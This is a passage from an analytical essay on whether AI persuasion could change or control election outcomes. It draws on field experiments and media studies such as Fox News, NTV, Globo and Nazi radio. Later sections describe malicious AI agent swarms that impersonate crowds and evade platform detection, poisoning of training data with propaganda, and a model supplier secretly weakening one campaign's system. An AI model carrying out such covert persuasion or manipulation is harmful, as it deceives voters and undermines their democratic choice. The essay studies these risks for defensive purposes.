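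| Wisconsin, president, 2020 | 20,682 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Michigan, president, 2024 | 80,103 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Pennsylvania, president, 2024 | 120,266 | 1.7 | No |
| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 1,269,501 | 3.8 | No |

The low case would have reversed none of them. In Florida in 2000, it would have narrowed the gap by about 240 votes, less than half of what Al Gore needed.

US presidential candidates need a majority in the Electoral College, where most states give all their votes to whoever wins the state, so small shifts in a few states can change who becomes president. The high case would have elected Al Gore in 2000 and Hillary Clinton in 2016, when Donald Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania by less than a point each. In 2020 it would have moved Arizona, Georgia, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin from Joe Biden to Trump and re-elected him. It would not have elected Kamala Harris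 in 2024, because she needed Pennsylvania and the shift would have been too small to win it.

The high estimate is 400 times the low one. Reach and votes changed per person together account for a factor of 100, so measuring those two better would narrow the range the most.

Even a perfect persuader can change the votes of only the people it reaches. Suppose 1% of the voters in Alder's election reply to Alder's system, and it converts every Birch supporter among them. About 5,100 of the 10,000 people who reply would be Birch supporters, and Birch would still win without them, by roughly 504,900 votes to 495,100. The 15,000 voters who switched to Alder are almost twice as many as the high case would produce in an electorate of a million, so Alder's victory required either an unusually willing audience or a way to reach voters who would never answer a text.

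### What a persuaded vote costs

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested what it takes to find that audience. They ran advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot, then ran others that offered $1 for a conversation. They also priced recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Estimated cost per vote |
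|---|---|---|
| Unpaid invitation on Meta | $3.68 | $74 |
| Invitation on Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the AI cost only about five cents per conversation, and the rest of the cost was for getting someone's attention. Chen and colleagues assumed that each conversation changed the equivalent of 0.05 votes, because support for an immigration policy was still about 5 points higher a month later. They put the cost of persuading a voter with a YouTube advertisement at $100.

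The comparison with advertisements depends very much on how much weaker persuasion is outside a survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. They used the lowest answer for the advertisements but assumed the chatbot would keep its full effect. With the median answer, winning a vote with an advertisement would cost about $7, far less than with any of the chatbots. Some discount for the chatbots seems necessary too, although someone who chooses to type replies is probably more attentive than someone waiting for a video to start. Chen and colleagues noticed that people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than people from Meta did.

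Money would not have solved the problem of scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. The reply rate in Wisconsin was almost exactly the same. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the invitation to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. They thought these totals might be upper limits, because people respond more readily to a university than to most other senders.

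If those 57,000 votes were spread evenly over the country, only about 4,000 would fall in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin. Trump would have won all three states in 2020, and tied Biden in the Electoral College, if about 21,500 Biden voters there had switched to him. A campaign would concentrate on such states, but it would then have fewer people to invite. AI models have become more persuasive since that study. A 50% larger effect would cut the cost per vote by a third and raise the 57,000 votes to about 85,000, but it wouldn't make anyone more willing to start a conversation.

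### What happened in the 2026 midterms

By mid-October, campaigns across the United States had spent more than $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to Wesleyan Media Project figures in Amos (2026), *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising*. Republican groups accounted for about 80% of the messages. Democrats then won control of Congress, and James Talarico, one of the candidates opponents most often depicted in fake AI videos, won a Senate seat in Texas. Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning how to use the technology, according to Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

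This is weak evidence about persuasion. Nobody assigned the advertisements at random, so Republicans might have done worse without them. Many used AI to make striking pictures, such as one of a candidate for governor of California dressed as a gladiator. That saves money on filming but has little to do with what made AI persuasive in the experiments. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups that favoured the AI industry also struggled to turn their spending into victories.

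The pattern of results across districts is more informative, because if AI had given a few campaigns a large advantage, their candidates should have done much better than the rest of their party. Grossmann interviewed the analyst Will Jordan, who compared each House district's result with its vote in the previous presidential election and found an unusually uniform swing to the Democrats, with few outliers. This uniformity makes local effects of many points unlikely, unless rival campaigns cancelled out each other's gains. It doesn't rule out an effect of one or two points in a close race, or one that was the same everywhere.

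AI may reach more people when they start the conversation themselves. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. That is about eight times the reply rate in Wisconsin and not far below the 10% in the high case. Most political questions to chatbots asked for facts, such as the date of the election, rather than advice on whom to support. But a company that runs a popular chatbot already has people talking to it, and getting people to talk is the biggest difficulty for campaigns.

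### Contests without party labels

The near-zero estimate applies to general elections, in which the ballot lists each candidate's party. Kalla and Broockman found larger effects in contests without party labels. Ordinary campaign contact moved votes on ballot measures by 3.2 points on average. If a campaign reached half the electorate with such contact and the other side did nothing, it would gain 1.6 points and shift the margin by 3.2, twice the shift in the high case for AI. Leaflets don't need a reply, so AI might move more votes in these contests by writing better leaflets than by holding conversations.

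The estimate for primaries, 4.5 points, is less certain because it comes from only seven results, which vary widely. But it makes sense that voters choosing between two members of the same party would be easier to persuade. In a safe district, whoever wins the primary is almost certain to take the seat. Many American towns also elect mayors, councils and school boards without party labels.

Sceptics can answer that voters often find a party cue even when the ballot leaves it out. Wisconsin's judicial elections are officially nonpartisan, yet both parties' supporters knew which side Taylor was on. News coverage and endorsements provide similar cues in a prominent referendum. Obscure contests are therefore the most exposed. A school board race may attract so little attention that a few hundred votes decide it, but an outsider also has less reason to pay for persuasion there. Someone who wanted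 many small offices at once might still consider it good value.

### Turnout

A campaign can also win by getting its supporters to vote, and Kalla and Broockman accept that campaigns do this effectively. Turnout was the main factor in the 2026 midterms, when people who had voted for Harris in 2024 were far more likely to vote again than people who had voted for Trump. Most of the extra signatures that AI won in the petition experiments also came from existing supporters.

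Getting a non-voter to turn out changes the gap between candidates by one vote, while getting a voter to switch sides changes it by two. If the AI in the high case brought out non-voters at the same rate as it changed votes, it would move the gap by about 0.8 points instead of 1.6. That would still have been enough to change the result in Michigan in 2016 or Georgia in 2020.

Simon and Altay cite an eight-month online advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters, whose effects on turnout were real but much smaller than commentators often assume. Rival campaigns can mobilise their supporters too. A sceptic can also argue that mobilisation does less harm to the popular will than conversion, because someone who votes for a candidate she already preferred is expressing her own judgment. That argument doesn't apply to messages that keep people at home. Before New Hampshire's 2024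 presidential primary, AI-generated calls in Biden's voice told Democrats not to vote.

### Repeated contact and changing loyalties

Most experiments measure a single conversation, but a campaign could talk to the same person every week. How much repetition would add depends on how fast the effects fade. Suppose every conversation moves someone by the same amount, and 40% of any shift survives each month. With one conversation a month, the total approaches 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + …, or about 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. With one a week, it approaches nearly five times.

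Those totals assume that later conversations work as well as the first. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tried to test this with short news articles about legalising marijuana. They surveyed people three times, about a week apart, and showed some of them an article in each of the first two surveys. They found that a single article or video clip could affect opinions for a week or more. But even with 7,393 people at the start, they couldn't tell whether a second article added to the effect of the first, and they concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of participants. In earlier studies they review, a second exposure added less than the first, or nothing.

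Sceptics therefore have some reason to doubt that effects build up. A campaign that gets a reply from only one in a hundred people will also struggle to get ten replies from any one of them. Systems that people already talk to every day don't have this problem, but the hidden arguments in the eight-week experiment moved opinion by only one point.

The sceptics' case depends most on stable party loyalty, so most of the limits described here would not apply to a persuader who could change that loyalty. Field experiments last weeks or months and would probably miss a gradual change. Suppose a persuader moved a net 0.2% of voters from one party to the other each year, and they stayed. An experiment as precise as Kalla and Broockman's meta-analysis could not distinguish one year's effect from zero, but after ten years the gap between the parties would have changed by 4 points, more than any margin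 in the table of close elections.

Sceptics reply that loyalties last because they come from family, religion and other groups, which a series of messages cannot easily replace. A slow change would also give the losing party several elections in which to notice and respond. These are good reasons to expect such a persuader to struggle, but they are based on decades in which no persuader could hold a private conversation with every voter. Some studies of partisan television, whose audiences watched for years, have found larger effects on votes than experiments with single messages would predict.

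## What one-sided mass media have done to election results

A partisan broadcaster's effect on votes is harder to measure than that of a campaign that texts strangers, because the broadcaster's audience chose to tune in.

### Viewers who already agree

In a 2003 survey, 33% of Fox News viewers wrongly believed that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, compared with 22% of everyone surveyed. Fox may have misled its viewers, or people already inclined to believe the weapons had been found may have preferred Fox. DellaVigna and Kaplan explain in *The Political Impact of Media Bias* that surveys like this can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. The gap remained after the pollsters accounted for party affiliation, but Republicans who watch different channels probably differ in other ways too.

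Random assignment would solve the problem, but no researcher can give half a country a new television channel for four years. A natural experiment instead uses events that happened to divide people in a similar way. Fox News launched in October 1996, and by June 2000 about 17% of Americans watched it regularly. Most got it by cable, and local cable companies could carry only a limited number of channels. Companies in neighbouring towns added Fox in different years, often for reasons unrelated to politics.

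DellaVigna and Kaplan compared 9,256 towns. Towns with Fox News in 2000 had already been more Republican in 1996, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. But that difference disappeared when they compared towns in the same area with similar cable systems. Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in other towns in the same congressional district, and 0.7 points more than in other towns in the same county.

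### What a persuasion rate measures

An effect of 0.4 points looks tiny, but most people in those towns never watched Fox, and many of those who did were already Republicans. The *persuasion rate* allows for both. It is the share of people reached by a message, and not already convinced, who change their behaviour because of it. The formula in DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, amounts to

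*f* = 100 × (*t* − *c*) / (*e* × (1 − *y*))

Here *t* and *c* are the shares of the treatment and control groups who take the action the message promotes, *e* is the share of the treatment group who received the message minus the share of the control group who did, and *y* is the share who would have taken the action without the message.

In their example, leaflets urging people to vote raise turnout by 1 point. Only 10% of the treatment group received a leaflet, and 80% of people would have voted without one. The persuasion rate is therefore 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 get the leaflet, and 80 of those would have voted anyway. The leaflet persuades 10 of the remaining 20 to vote.

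The formula assumes that the message reaches people at random and works equally well on everyone who is not yet convinced. Neither is quite true of television, because viewers choose their channels, and those who choose a channel may be easier for it to persuade than those who avoid it. So a rate for Fox viewers can't predict what would happen if everyone had to watch.

DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that Fox News persuaded 4% to 8% of the relevant audience to vote Republican. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the rate at 11.6%. The estimate depends on how researchers count viewers and treat people who would otherwise not have voted.

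Alder's share rose by 1.5 points, from 49% to 50.5%, and 51% of voters had started out against Alder. By the same formula, if the AI systems reached everyone, their persuasion rate was 1.5 / 0.51, or about 2.9%, which is lower than any of these estimates for Fox. If they reached only a tenth of voters, it was 29%. They could not have produced this shift by reaching fewer than 2.9% of voters, because the rate would have had to exceed 100%.

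### Fox News from 2000 to 2008

About 35% of households could get Fox by cable in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it added 0.15 to 0.2 points to the Republican vote nationally, or roughly 200,000 votes. They think this probably decided the presidential election, which turned on 537 votes in Florida. Fox seems to have moved some viewers towards the Republican party as a whole. Its Senate candidates gained about 0.7 points where Fox was available, even though the channel hardly mentioned most of them, and the effect was not clearly larger in New York, where Fox covered Hillary Clinton's Senate campaign heavily and critically.

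Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, report that nearly 40% of the places the earlier study had counted as lacking Fox in 2000 did have it. Using better records, they revise the earlier estimate to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. They also study later elections, when almost every cable system carried Fox and few towns without it were left for comparison.

Martin and Yurukoglu used the channel's number instead. People watched Fox more when it was channel 25 than when it was channel 65, and the number depended largely on which slots were free when the local cable company added it. Cable companies might have given Fox a low number where people already liked it, so Martin and Yurukoglu checked satellite subscribers, who had the same channel numbers everywhere. These subscribers did not watch more Fox in places where cable gave it a low number, which suggests that local taste did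 not explain the difference.

A typical difference in channel number led people to watch an average of about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week, and this raised the Republican vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people it affected. That is a surprisingly large effect for 2.5 minutes, but the extra viewing may not have been spread evenly. The average would also rise by about 2.5 minutes if one person in a hundred watched four more hours a week and everyone else watched the same amount as before.

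Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how channels change their views, and used it to simulate elections without Fox. The Republican share fell by 0.46 points in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008. The effect grew because Fox gained viewers and moved further to the right. George W. Bush won the 2004 popular vote by about 2.5 points, so by this estimate he would have lost the popular vote without Fox.

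The figure for 2000 is fairly secure because two different methods gave similar answers. The later figures depend much more on the model, which extrapolates from the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing to Fox's whole audience. Someone might also have launched a similar channel if Fox had not existed, though the direction of the change is still plausible.

The model also suggests that Fox was further to the right than the position that would have attracted the most viewers. An owner who valued influence might accept a smaller audience, though the result doesn't prove that this was the motive. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that a single owner of all the cable news channels would have had substantially greater potential influence on elections.

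### One dissenting channel and one edited debate

In Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only major television network that did not strongly support the government's party. It was independent of the government and reached about three quarters of the population, and the rest had no major alternative to pro-government television. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) compared similar areas with and without NTV's signal. Where people could watch NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower and the combined vote of the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher. Turnout was also 3.8 points lower, so some people may have stayed at home rather than vote for the opposition.

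The government party, Unity, won about 23% of the vote nationally, so 8.9 points was a large part of its support. The result also shows how much influence a single dissenting source can have. NTV had an advantage over Fox because many of its viewers had heard little criticism of the government on television before. To check that NTV hadn't simply attracted people who already planned to vote for the opposition, the researchers accounted for how viewers had intended to vote a month earlier. NTV's viewers were still more likely to vote for the opposition.

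In 1989, Brazil held its first direct presidential election since 1960. The left-wing candidate, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, faced Fernando Collor in the second round. Lula had promised to regulate broadcasting, which gave the dominant network, Globo, a motive to oppose him. All the main networks showed the final debate live, three days before the vote. The next evening, Globo's main news programme broadcast six minutes of highlights that gave Collor 72 more seconds than Lula. According to Globo's later account, an editor had asked for "the best of Collor and the worse of Lula".

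*Edited Democracy* (Cavgias, Corbi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which Brazilians recruited online watched either the highlights or an unedited part of the debate. Of those who saw the highlights, 22% thought Lula had won, compared with 53% of those who saw the unedited part. By 2019 both men were well-known former presidents, so the result shows that the editing favoured Collor but not how many votes it changed in 1989.

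To estimate the effect of Globo's debate highlights, researchers compared 3,922 municipalities that received Globo with 130 that received only other networks. People in both groups could have watched the debate, but only those with Globo could have seen its highlights. Lula's vote share was 1.9 percentage points lower where people had Globo, a loss of more than 1.25 million votes. It was 2.3 points lower where Globo was the only broadcaster and 1.7 points lower where it had competitors.

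This estimate has two weaknesses. It covers everything Globo broadcast in the 32 days between the rounds, and the effect appears in the full data only after the researchers adjust for how people voted in the first round. The adjustment is reasonable because supporters of the 20 eliminated candidates could no longer vote for them, and those candidates were popular in different regions. When the researchers compared only neighbouring municipalities, Lula did worse in those with Globo even without the adjustment.

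Polls from the days around the debate cover a shorter period and show a much larger loss, of 8.6 points. But the comparison depends on São Luís, the only state capital without Globo, so anything unusual there would distort it.

Collor won by 53% to 47%. Another 1.9 points would have left Lula at 48.9%, short of victory, while another 8.6 would have made him president. *Quem viu debate editado em 1989 votou mais em Fernando Collor*, published by Insper, the Brazilian university where one of the researchers works, reports the researchers' view that the effect could in theory have reversed the result. The highlights probably reduced Lula's vote, but the evidence that they changed the outcome is much weaker because it relies on the polls.

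### German radio under two governments

A broadcaster that changes sides allows a sharper test, because the same transmitters carry opposite messages to the same places. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) studies such a case. German radio largely avoided politics until 1929. The government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, then introduced pro-government political news and denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. When Adolf Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took control of the radio and used it to campaign for an election five weeks later.

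The researchers estimated the strength of the radio signal in each place from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain. While radio supported the government, the Nazis gained fewer votes where reception was good. After the Nazis took over radio, they gained more votes in those places. Lasting differences between places, such as wealth or religion, could not easily explain why the effect reversed when the political slant of the programmes did.

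Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, instead of about 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933, instead of 43.9%. The 2.9-point difference in 1933 is about a quarter of what the party had gained in the previous four months. The Nazis' nationalist allies won about 8%, which gave the two parties a narrow majority of the vote. Without radio they might have had about 49%. But Hitler was already chancellor and his government was arresting Communist leaders, so losing that majority might not have removed him.

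The table lists these cases. Cavgias and colleagues collected the persuasion rates for the later Fox study and for NTV to compare with their own.

| Case | What researchers compared | Length of exposure | Effect on votes | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 2000 (DellaVigna and Kaplan) | Towns with and without Fox on cable | Up to four years | Republicans up 0.4 to 0.7 points | 4–8% |
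| Fox News, 2000–2008 (Martin and Yurukoglu) | Places where Fox had a low or high channel number | Four years per election | Republicans up 0.5 points in 2000, 3.6 in 2004 and 6.3 in 2008 | 27–58% |
| NTV, Russia, 1999 (Enikolopov and colleagues) | Areas with and without the signal | Three months | Government party down 8.9 points | 7.7% |
| Globo, Brazil, 1989 (Cavgias and colleagues) | Municipalities with and without the signal | One six-minute item | Lula down 1.9 points | 6.2% |
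| Pro-government radio, Germany, 1930 (Adena and colleagues) | Places with stronger and weaker reception | About a year | Nazis down 4.1 points | – |
| Nazi radio, Germany, 1933 (Adena and colleagues) | Places with stronger and weaker reception | Five weeks | Nazis up 2.9 points | – |

The vote effects measure two different things. The German figures and the later Fox figures are estimates of how a whole country would have voted without the broadcasts. The others compare places where people could receive the channel with places where they couldn't.

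### Changing what individuals watch and read

Natural experiments show that votes moved but reveal little about what viewers were thinking. To study this, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who also ran the studies of campaign contact, paid regular Fox viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN for four weeks in September 2020. They chose at random which of the willing viewers to pay. The paid viewers watched a median of seven hours a week and had to pass quizzes about the programmes to get the money. Picot interviewed the two researchers about the experiment in *Priority Theme Spotlight*.

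Nearly all of them were Republicans who supported Donald Trump and disliked CNN, so Broockman and Kalla thought the participants might reject everything they heard. Instead, they came to see Covid-19 as more important and became less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. Their rating of Trump fell by 3 points. But the experiment had no detectable effect on whom they voted for.

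Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the change to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each network leaves out news that would embarrass its own side. Alder's selective campaign did the same when it omitted the emergency ward. After a month of watching CNN, the viewers were also more likely to doubt that Fox would report something bad Trump had done. They could notice what Fox had left out once they had another source of news.

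*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on social media. In the summer of 2023, users of X could choose between a feed of recent posts from accounts they followed and one selected by an algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. The algorithmic feed had more conservative posts, more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations.

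Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on several issues. They were 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party identification and their hostility to the other party didn't change.

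People who had been using the algorithm and switched it off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had already changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on began following more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. This could explain why an earlier experiment that switched off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect. But nobody switched the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, and only about 1,200 of them took part.

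### When one-sided media moved votes, and when they failed

Broadcasters tended to have more effect when their audience had few other sources. NTV had the most influence on people who knew little about politics and used fewer other sources. Globo hurt Lula somewhat more where it had no competitors, and Fox moved fewer votes in towns with more cable channels. The Fox result could mean only that people with more channels watched less Fox. Either way, having an alternative seems to reduce a broadcaster's influence, even if nobody weighs the two sides as carefully as the theory of competing persuaders requires.

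Weak party ties also seem to have mattered. Brazil's 1989 election began with 22 candidates, many of them little known, and almost half of voters preferred no party. *Media manipulation in young democracies* (Cavgias, Corbi and colleagues, 2024) stresses this electoral inexperience in explaining how one broadcast could lose Lula so many votes. By contrast, the Fox viewers who watched CNN for a month had firm party loyalties, and watching it changed their beliefs but not their votes.

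Fox News moved votes in the United States, where party loyalties are strong, but it had years to do so. Brazil and Germany show that long exposure isn't always necessary. Long exposure may help most when a persuader has to weaken existing loyalties, which would fit both the large estimates for Fox in 2008 and the small effects of short campaigns in the United States.

Audiences also respond to whether a source seems to be speaking against its own interests. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a study in which newspaper endorsements influenced readers only when the paper backed a candidate it would not normally support. Another study they cite found that American newspapers had no significant effect on how many votes Republicans won from 1868 to 1940, when many papers were openly partisan. Globo, by contrast, had publicly promised balanced coverage, so its viewers had less reason to discount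 the highlights.

One-sided media may sometimes move voters away from the side it favours. Before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, researchers gave some households a free subscription to the conservative *Washington Times*. If anything, those households moved towards the Democrat, although the change could have been chance. DellaVigna and Kaplan suggest that this was because the paper still had to report scandals that were hurting Republicans at the time.

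Nazi propaganda backfired in some places. Adena and colleagues could not use election results from the period after the dictatorship was secure, so they measured antisemitism by deportations of Jews, most of which followed denunciations by other Germans, and by open letters to a Nazi newspaper. Radio increased both in areas with a long history of antisemitism, including some where Jews had been massacred in the fourteenth century. It reduced both in areas that had Jewish communities but no such history, perhaps because listeners there concluded from the broadcasts that the regime was worse than they had thought.

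### What carries over to chatbots

Fox's persuasion rate is a better guide than survey experiments to how a chatbot might affect votes, but only if people use the chatbot for politics as much as Fox viewers used Fox. One 30-second advertisement tested in a laboratory in the early 1990s had a persuasion rate of about 8%. That is as high as DellaVigna and Kaplan's top estimate for years of Fox, but the advertisement is very unlikely to have changed as many real votes.

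Suppose the 8% of American adults who used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election had all used the same one, half of them opposed the party it promoted, and it persuaded 8% of that half. It would have moved about 0.3% of votes (0.08 × 0.5 × 0.08) and changed the gap between the parties by about 0.6 points, enough to decide a very close election. But most of those people only asked for facts, and in the eight-week experiment a chatbot that argued secretly had little effect.

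People watched more Fox News because of the channel number their cable company gave it, and many people will similarly use whichever AI assistant comes with their phone or search engine. A company could therefore gain an audience for a slanted assistant without persuading anyone to choose it.

The findings from Russia and Brazil apply best to countries where one company or the government controls most of what people hear. If a state required every chatbot to support it, conditions might resemble those in Russia in 1999, and a single foreign or independent chatbot might then shift votes as NTV did. In the United States and Europe, people can choose among several chatbots as well as the press, so effects as large as NTV's seem less likely.

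Because Globo broadcast its highlights to everyone at once, critics could object immediately. Actors from its own soap operas protested outside its headquarters the next day, and researchers could still measure the bias from the recording thirty years later. Private chatbot summaries of a debate would leave no such shared recording. A company could also start slanting its summaries as late as Globo did, two days before the election, leaving its opponents almost no time to find out.

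An AI system might avoid the backlash that Nazi radio provoked among hostile listeners. A broadcast sends everyone the same words, but a chatbot can find out a person's views and leave out whatever would offend them. In experiments, tailoring arguments to individuals added little to AI's average effect, but it might be more useful for preventing a backlash than for making the arguments more convincing.

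The experiment on X suggests how an AI system could have a lasting effect even though the effect of a conversation fades. If a chatbot recommends a podcast or newsletter and the user subscribes, the new source will keep supplying arguments long after the user has forgotten the chat. The AI experiments measured opinions after the conversations, but a study of lasting influence would also need to record which sources people had started to follow.

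A biased chatbot's effect on votes may be harder to detect than Fox's was. DellaVigna and Kaplan could study Fox because it reached some towns years before others. They point out that researchers can hardly do the same for the old broadcast networks, which are available almost everywhere. An AI company can change its system for every user on the same day. Unless it keeps some users on the old version, researchers will have no similar group for comparison.

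## Whether a persuasive advantage could decide who governs

By DellaVigna and Kaplan's estimate, Fox News probably decided the 2000 US presidential election. But nobody at Fox could have known beforehand that 537 votes in Florida would decide the result. The channel influenced who governed but did not control it, because an actor controls an election only if whichever candidate it backs would win.

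Control requires:

- a lead over rival persuaders that survives their attempts to answer
- reach, meaning access to enough voters who might change their choice
- enough certainty, before the vote, that the persuasion will settle the result
- no correction, either by opponents during the campaign or by courts and officials afterwards

Certainty is the hardest of these to achieve, because nobody knows exactly how an election would otherwise turn out. Suppose forecasts put Alder 2 points behind Birch, with a standard error of 4 points on the gap. The table shows how much a persuader could improve Alder's chances.

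| Shift in the gap towards Alder | Chance that Alder wins |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 1.6 points | 46% |
| 5 points | 77% |
| 8.6 points | 95% |

In the high case worked out earlier, an AI campaign moved the gap by 1.6 points. That would help Alder a lot, but a persuader who wanted to be 95% sure of the result would need a shift more than five times as large. A persuader trying to influence a whole legislature could manage with a smaller shift in each race. With the same 1.6-point shift in 20 such races, they would expect to change about three results, without knowing in advance which ones.

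Today's AI systems are more persuasive than people in text, but rival campaigns can usually rent the same models. The systems also fall well short of reaching enough voters, or changing votes reliably enough, to decide who governs. Whether voters could later correct the result is harder to judge. Opponents have little to answer when the persuasion happens in private conversations, but a losing party can usually try again at the next election.

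### Campaigns and their backers

A rich candidate or donor could pay for the best available system and for voters' attention. Hackenburg and colleagues expect influence could flow to those who already have the most resources, because AI can replace the professional persuaders they now employ. They add that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

The main obstacle is reaching enough voters. If 1% of the million voters in Alder's election replied to a text, as in Wisconsin, and each conversation added an average of 0.05 votes, Alder would gain 500 votes but needs just over 10,000. Ten times as many replies and twice the effect would bring the gain to 10,000, almost enough, but Birch could then copy the method. A backer would do better with exclusive use of a model, which only the company that built it could grant.

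### A government in office

A government can write the rules for chatbots, choose when some votes take place and put pressure on the courts that hear complaints. It may therefore be able to persuade voters and also stop others from correcting its advantage. Evidence from German radio in 1933 and Russian television in 1999 suggests that one-sided broadcasting can move votes by several percentage points when people have few other sources of information.

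A persuasive advantage would be most useful to a government that holds real elections but dominates the media. Rulers who can silence every opponent hardly need to persuade anyone, and where opponents remain free, they can argue back.

Governments can also use a quick vote to create the appearance of a popular will. In 2025 Hungary's government took a few weeks to organise a consultation on Ukraine's accession to the European Union. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026) writes that the consultation was not binding but lent popular support to the prime minister's veto.

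### Referendums that citizens start

Altman thinks AI may have its greatest effect on referendums that citizens start themselves, rather than on elections for representatives. In some countries, people who collect enough signatures can put a proposed law, or the repeal of an existing one, to a national vote. His research suggests that these votes can work as a safety valve for grievances if civil society is strong and the public has time to deliberate.

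Such votes have been fairly rare because organisers need lawyers to draft a text that will survive in court, volunteers to gather signatures and money to campaign. AI can draft the law, direct the volunteers to likely supporters and write the messages. Altman imagines a European country in 2029 where an AI-run campaign gets a mass deportation law onto the ballot and wins 58% of the vote, while unions and charities are still organising their response.

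The experiments support part of Altman's argument. AI has persuaded people to sign real petitions, and ordinary campaigning moves more votes on ballot measures than in general elections. But Altman expects messages tailored to each voter to be "vastly more effective" than broadcasts, whereas personal data made AI only slightly more persuasive in experiments. Hungary's government called one of his two real examples of hasty votes and Qatar's emir called the other, so neither was a citizens' initiative. In the Qatari vote, 90.6% of voters approved ending legislative elections.

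Altman proposes a compulsory gap between the day a proposal qualifies for the ballot and the day people vote on it. More than half of a conversation's effect can fade within a month, so a gap would weaken the effect of a single round of persuasion. It would do less against a campaign able to talk to everyone again in the week before the vote.

A citizens' initiative usually decides whether a law passes, not who holds office. But where voters can amend the constitution by initiative, a successful campaign could change term limits or the electoral system, and so affect who governs for years afterward.

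### Foreign states and invented crowds

A foreign state can rarely campaign openly, so it has a strong reason to create fake local supporters. Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to do this on Twitter in 2016. About 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI removes many of the limits on such operations. Their paper, which *Science* published in January 2026, defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas and test many versions of a message to find what works.

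A swarm could partly get around the problem of reach, because nobody has to agree to a conversation. People scrolling through a local forum would see that everyone seemed to have turned against Birch. Schroeder and colleagues think people change their opinions based more on what their peers appear to believe than on evidence. A reader who sees forty accounts agree may mistake them for forty independent judgments when there is only one.

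They also explain that well-meaning swarms might not restore the balance, because honest groups can't impersonate people and platforms tend to reward outrage over careful argument. Another tactic is to flood the web with articles that AI companies will collect as training data. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to do this, since it copies articles across hundreds of sites that few people visit. If the tactic works, chatbots would repeat the propaganda to voters.

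Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional. *AI swarms could hijack democracy*, a UBC News account from one researcher's university, describes full-scale swarms as still theoretical. Platforms can look for suspicious coordination, though swarms may learn to imitate the uneven rhythm of real movements. The main obstacle to controlling an election's outcome is that a foreign operator would struggle to know which voters its personas had reached, let alone whether it had changed enough votes. A state that only wants to cause confusion has an easier task, because people could distrust the result even more after discovering its swarm.

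### The company that supplies both sides

The offsetting argument depends on Alder and Birch having separate persuaders. If they rent their systems from the same company, that company can decide how well each one works. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier could then gain power even if both campaigns had equal access, for example by choosing which positions its models would argue for.

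In the earlier example with two very strong systems, Birch lost because Alder's system won over 48% of the other side's persuadable supporters and Birch's won over only 40%. A company that supplied both systems could create that difference by secretly making Birch's a sixth less effective than Alder's. Birch's campaign would have little reason to suspect this, because it would still see its system convert 60,000 people.

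A company with a popular assistant also has the best reach of anyone who might hold a persuasive advantage, because people bring it their questions. The evidence that it could use this reach to move votes is mixed. X's feed algorithm changed some users' opinions but not their party identification, and the chatbot that argued secretly for eight weeks had little effect.

The company would also have to keep its staff quiet and avoid detection by outside testers, while its rivals offered users an alternative. A supplier with most of the market would face much weaker checks than five competing suppliers. The dominant supplier would still need to know how close the race was and how many votes it could move, but it could learn more about both than anyone else because it could read users' conversations.

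### An AI system with aims of its own

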